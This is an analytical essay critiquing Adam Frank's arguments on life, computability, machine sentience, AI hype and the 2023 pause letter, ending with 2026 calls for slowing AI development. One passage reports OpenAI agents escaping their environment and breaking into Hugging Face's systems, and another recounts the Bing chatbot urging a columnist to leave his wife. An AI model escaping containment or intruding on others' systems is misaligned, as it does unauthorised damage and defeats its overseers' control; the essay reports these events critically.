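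*Will a Machine Ever Behave Like a Life Form?*, published by Mind Matters, puts more weight on the lack of a disproof. It likens Rosen's problem to the NP-complete problems of computer science and wrongly says that these are not computable. A computer can solve any NP-complete problem by trying every possibility, although nobody knows a method that is always fast. The page closes with an appeal to support work on "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Rosen's argument would be odd support for that, since it applies to bacteria as much as to people. Frank also says that the difference Rosen describes lies in organisation, not in a vital essence outside physical law.

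### Jonas and the God who cannot see life

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) studied under Martin Heidegger, fled Nazi Germany and fought in the British Army before writing *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). As Frank retells it, Jonas's argument begins with a God with the knowledge that the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined. This God knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the whole future from them. Jonas asks whether this God could tell living things from dead ones.

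A stone stays much the same collection of atoms, but an organism constantly replaces its atoms while keeping its organisation. Jonas calls this activity metabolism. His God sees one arrangement of particles after another, and Jonas holds that no momentary arrangement, however detailed, reveals what being alive is. Frank gives the example of a living body and a newly dead one.

Jonas argues that metabolism gives a cell an inside and an outside, and that the cell keeps itself distinct from its surroundings in a way that a stone does not. The cell is free in that sense, but it must keep taking in material or die, and Jonas calls this combination "needful freedom". An organism therefore always has a purpose, if only to stay alive. Jonas thinks even bacteria have a degree of sentience, the capacity to feel or experience anything at all.

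Frank's God could probably find out more than Frank allows. It could compare arrangements at different times and find patterns that persist while atoms pass through them. It could also calculate that one body would keep breathing and the other would decay. It might not care about the difference or have a word for it, but it would have the information. It plausibly couldn't find out what being the organism feels like, so the argument's force comes mostly from experience, not metabolism. A Substack reader understood the argument the same way, commenting that a superintelligence that knew the position of every atom still wouldn't know how it feels to be alive.

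Frank connects the two by saying that the self-referential loop of a cell's actions "is experience", in a sense. He doesn't argue for this claim, though he needs it more than any other. The literature on autopoiesis offers a counterexample. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined that word in the 1970s to describe a system's continual production of itself. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) describes Bittorio, a simulated ring of simple cells that Varela and others used to illustrate a closed, autonomous system. Bittorio responds to some patterns in its surroundings and ignores others, but even its creators didn't think it had meaningful experience. Jonas could exclude it because it doesn't metabolise, but he would have to explain what metabolism adds to the loop.

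One reader on Substack called the essay beautiful and thought-provoking. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes, in a short note on his website, called it a good article but judged that "ultimately the argument is not successful". He summarised the argument's steps without saying which of them fails (Downes, 2026).

### From life to intelligence

Frank connects life to AI with one observation, that "the only systems that indisputably display intelligence are alive". He infers that people who don't understand life are probably missing something essential about intelligence. By the end of the essay he has dropped "indisputably" and says that living things are the only systems that show agency, sentience and intelligence.

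The word "indisputably" removes AI from the sample before the comparison starts. The cases that remain also share DNA, cells and a common ancestor, so we can't tell from them which shared feature matters. In 1850 every heavier-than-air flyer that could stay up under its own power was alive, and anyone who concluded that powered flight required life would have been proved wrong within about fifty years. Frank's cautious version is still reasonable advice about where to look, but it doesn't show that a lifeless system can't be intelligent.

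Even if Rosen's result held, Frank would still have to show that intelligence depends on the part of life that can't be computed. Living things do many computable things, including long division, and a machine can do these without simulating a whole cell. *Naturalizing relevance realization* attempts something like this by extending Rosen's loop to argue that agency and cognition are not computational, but anyone who doubts Rosen's proof will want an independent argument.

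It is also unclear whether anything in nature is noncomputable in the relevant way. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that the proofs of undecidability in physics all rely on some infinity, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature. They consider radioactive decay a likely case of noncomputable behaviour, because no algorithm could predict when an atom will decay. But an engineer who needed that behaviour in a machine could connect the machine to a radioactive source.

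### Could a machine feel anything?

Sentience is harder to assess than intelligence because we can't test for it in the same way. An LLM trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. The Neurologica blog's *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) suggests that experiments alone may never settle whether consciousness needs biology.

Functionalists think it does not. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace the computational version of the view to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The same program can run on very different hardware, and creatures with very different bodies can presumably be in the same mental state, such as pain. Putnam's explanation was that a mental state consists in how it responds to inputs, affects other states and leads to behaviour. If so, anything that runs the right program has the mental state, whether it is made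 of neurons or silicon. A functionalist could accept everything Jonas says about metabolism and regard metabolism as just how organisms happen to power and protect their minds. Antikythera's *Survival* goes further and treats living things as computational systems, which need a boundary and an energy supply to survive in a messy world.

Bishop and Nasuto reject functionalism because they think it confuses a description with the thing described. They repeat the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Functionalists usually answer that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the disagreement is over whether a mind is more like a storm or a calculation. Neither comparison settles the matter, and Frank's essays don't discuss the functionalist reply.

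Rosen's ideas fit awkwardly with Frank's argument here. Siekmann reports that Rosen followed his teacher's motto, "Throw away the physics, keep the organisation", and held that biological functions don't depend on what the parts are made of. That is close to what functionalists say about minds. Jonas's organism has to take in matter to avoid dying, a requirement that doesn't apply to a diagram of maps. A silicon system with the right organisation might therefore meet Rosen's definition of life but not Jonas's, and Frank doesn't say which he would follow.

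If Frank follows Jonas, today's chatbots are clearly not alive, because they have no metabolism and do nothing to keep their hardware running. But Bishop and Nasuto, who also think consciousness depends on metabolism, leave open the possibility of an artificial system with the right physical processes. Frank accepts that life needs no vital essence, so he has no obvious reason to rule out such a machine either.

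## Hype, early release and the danger of conforming to machines

Frank objects to two exaggerated claims about AI in his Big Think essays. In the hallucination essay, he objects to the belief that machine sentience is imminent, whether the believer expects it to bring prosperity or catastrophe. In the Jonas essay, he objects to the belief that superintelligence could emerge at any moment, which is the one he calls "hype".

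Even if chatbots have no experience, as Frank argues, we can't infer from that when superintelligence might arrive. He says he has "basic technical grounds" for doubting that it is near, but he never states them.

### Forecasts of superintelligence

Informed people disagree about the timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics.

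The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026), he gave a median date of 2040. He still saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan come closest to supplying the reasons Frank left out. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that AI performs far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. But they also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

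None of these forecasters expects superintelligence "at any moment", so Frank can fairly call that hype, but his complaint doesn't extend to the claim that it might come soon. Erdil is on the cautious side of the debate, and his one-in-five chance within little more than two years is too high to dismiss without an argument.

### Why Frank signed the pause letter

In his essay on the pause letter, Frank focuses on products that companies had already released. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, ChatGPT followed in November, and a commercial race began. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. If Frank is right about LLMs, the chatbot felt no love, and the episode shows that Microsoft released a product whose behaviour it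 had not foreseen. Frank compares the rush to release AI products with the spread of social media, which also reached the public long before anyone understood its effects.

For the dangers themselves he relies on Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. The researchers, all at the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas:

- **Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity**, such as repeating stereotypes about a religion.
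- **Information hazards.** The Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.
- **Misinformation**, including bad medical or legal advice.
- **Malicious uses**, such as fraud and disinformation campaigns.
- **Human-computer interaction**, where people trust a program too much because it sounds human.
- **Automation, access and environmental harms**, such as worse jobs and the environmental cost of running the models.

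None of the listed risks requires a conscious or superintelligent machine, which suits Frank's argument. But Weidinger and colleagues left out superintelligence, along with anything that depended on capabilities several years away, to limit the scope of their work. They didn't compare the risks they left out with the ones they listed, so the paper can't support Frank's view of which matter more.

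The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for a public and verifiable pause in training, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause didn't apply to systems already on the market.

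Frank wanted almost the reverse, with research continuing while companies stopped releasing its results to the public. A company could have kept selling GPT-4 to everyone under the letter's terms, or trained GPT-5 under Frank's as long as the model stayed in the laboratory. The two proposals overlap mainly in calling for someone to check a system before its public release.

Sutcliffe (2023), in *Large language models don’t need a pause on research*, came closer to Frank's position than the letter Frank signed did. She wanted an immediate product recall, which goes further than stopping new releases.

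### Checking the essay's facts

Frank reports that ChatGPT linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5 per cent. These figures are actually for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) tested in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. They had it complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to…" 100 times, then did the same for five other religious groups. They also gave it "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations were violent.

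OpenAI later trained its models on human ratings to reduce this kind of output, so ChatGPT might have been different. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that InstructGPT, the first model trained this way, had only a weak bias when the prompt said "Muslim", but much of the violence returned when the prompt used common Muslim names. ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's. It was weaker than the bias in the GPT-3 study, partly because the 2023 paper used a stricter definition of violence. Frank therefore named the wrong model, but GPT-3 and ChatGPT both had this bias.

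His medical example is weaker. In it, a chatbot told a patient who asked about suicide that it thought the patient should go ahead. The chatbot was again GPT-3, and the health technology company Nabla had invented the patient. Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire explain in *Doctor GPT-3* that they were testing the model for several medical jobs, although OpenAI had already warned in its guidelines that healthcare was a high-stakes use and had listed diagnosis as unsupported. They concluded that the model was nowhere near ready. The test is good evidence that GPT-3 was unsafe for patients, but nobody had released the model to patients, so the test is closer to an example of the caution Frank wanted.

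Frank also describes an LLM as searching a database. An LLM answers from its parameters and has no stored texts to search, although it can reproduce some passages from its training data. Weidinger and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 0.1 per cent of samples from GPT-2 contained text copied word for word. The correct description supports Frank's argument. An engineer could delete an offensive entry from a database, but Abid and colleagues found that GPT-3 varied the weapons and settings in its violent stories, so there was no small set of sentences to remove.

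### Objections to the letter

Critics said that nobody could enforce the letter. Gary Marcus, a scientist who signed it, wondered what would count as "more powerful than GPT-4" and how anyone would know, since OpenAI hadn't published the details of GPT-4's design or training. Frank's version would be easier to enforce because a product launch is public, unlike training. Regulators would still have to decide whether a trial with a thousand customers is a release, and a company couldn't take back a model once people had downloaded it.

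In *I didn’t sign “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, Douglass argued that the world needs AI quickly for problems such as climate change and disease. Frank would let scientists keep working on those problems, so this objection only partly applies to his proposal. But the public would have to wait for useful products, and companies would lose income that helps pay for the research.

A third group thought the letter focused on the wrong harms. The linguist Emily Bender told Marketplace in *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) that she agreed with some of the letter's policy ideas but considered its language "unhinged AI hype". She wanted attention on the risks that were already apparent. Frank agrees with her about the harms, so it is a little odd that he signed the letter. He also doesn't think these systems are minds, but the letter refers to "ever more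 powerful digital minds" in a passage quoted in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a problem that does apply to Frank. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, shouldn't GPT-5 be smarter and therefore safer? Weidinger and colleagues had already suggested an answer. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time may do more harm than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it and be unprepared when it fails. Some of the 21 risks, such as fraud, also get worse as models get better.

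Aaronson also reports a reason for signing that fits Frank's proposal better than the letter's. A colleague who had long been sceptical of AI doom explained that researchers had started writing papers about ChatGPT's safety problems, but GPT-4 made the work obsolete. Slower releases would have given them time to finish.

### What followed

The pause never happened. AI companies kept accelerating and invested vast sums in infrastructure, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Three years later, many of the people building the systems were looking for a way to slow down.

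In June 2026, Anthropic urged the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause or slowdown, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported. In July, employees of the leading AI companies released a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Laura Weidinger, whose list of risks Frank had used, also signed and warned in her comment against "a mindless race".

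The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a pause. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. In 2023, Frank had blamed the same competition for early release.

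In August, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to stay in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. The break-in exposes a gap in Frank's proposal, since agents can escape from a laboratory whether or not the public has access to them. It also doesn't fit his contrast between harmful products and robots "waking up", because the agents did unauthorised damage to Hugging Face regardless of whether they experienced anything.

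On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the average training penalty, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would score about 1.1, and one that gave each 1 per cent would score 100.

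Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

### Conforming to machines

Frank ends his essay on hallucination by predicting that AI will make us less human if we are "forced to conform to its limitations". He ended an earlier NBC essay, which Low (2019) reposted as *AI Might Not Kill Humans*, with a similar warning about unconscious machines confining people to a life that suits the machines.

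This could happen without anyone intending it. A tool handles some behaviour better than others, so people who depend on it favour that behaviour. Employers and schools then organise their work around the tool, and it becomes harder to do things any other way. Eventually people may forget that there was another way, or decide that whatever the tool couldn't handle didn't matter. The New Atlantis' *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors* offers the car as a precedent. Americans rebuilt their cities around it in the mid-twentieth century, putting highways through neighbourhoods and parking over watersheds, and many came to regret it.

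Weidinger and colleagues give a small example from language. Many Indians switch between languages depending on their mood and the situation. If a voice assistant works best in one language, they may speak only that language to it and lose a way of expressing emotion. The developers may not notice, because these users adapt instead of complaining.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about cultural topics, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians, and moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles in both what they wrote and how they wrote it.

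People can also converge when each of them benefits from the tool. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) report an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some were offered ideas from an LLM. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and better written, but those stories were also more alike.

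These experiments support part of Frank's warning, but they measured what people wrote with AI available, not how they wrote or thought afterwards. Stories becoming more alike is also a much smaller change than society becoming less human. The experiments also suggest that Frank is wrong to blame only AI's limitations. A better voice assistant would let people mix their languages again, but if AI gave better story ideas, writers might use it more and their stories might become more alike.
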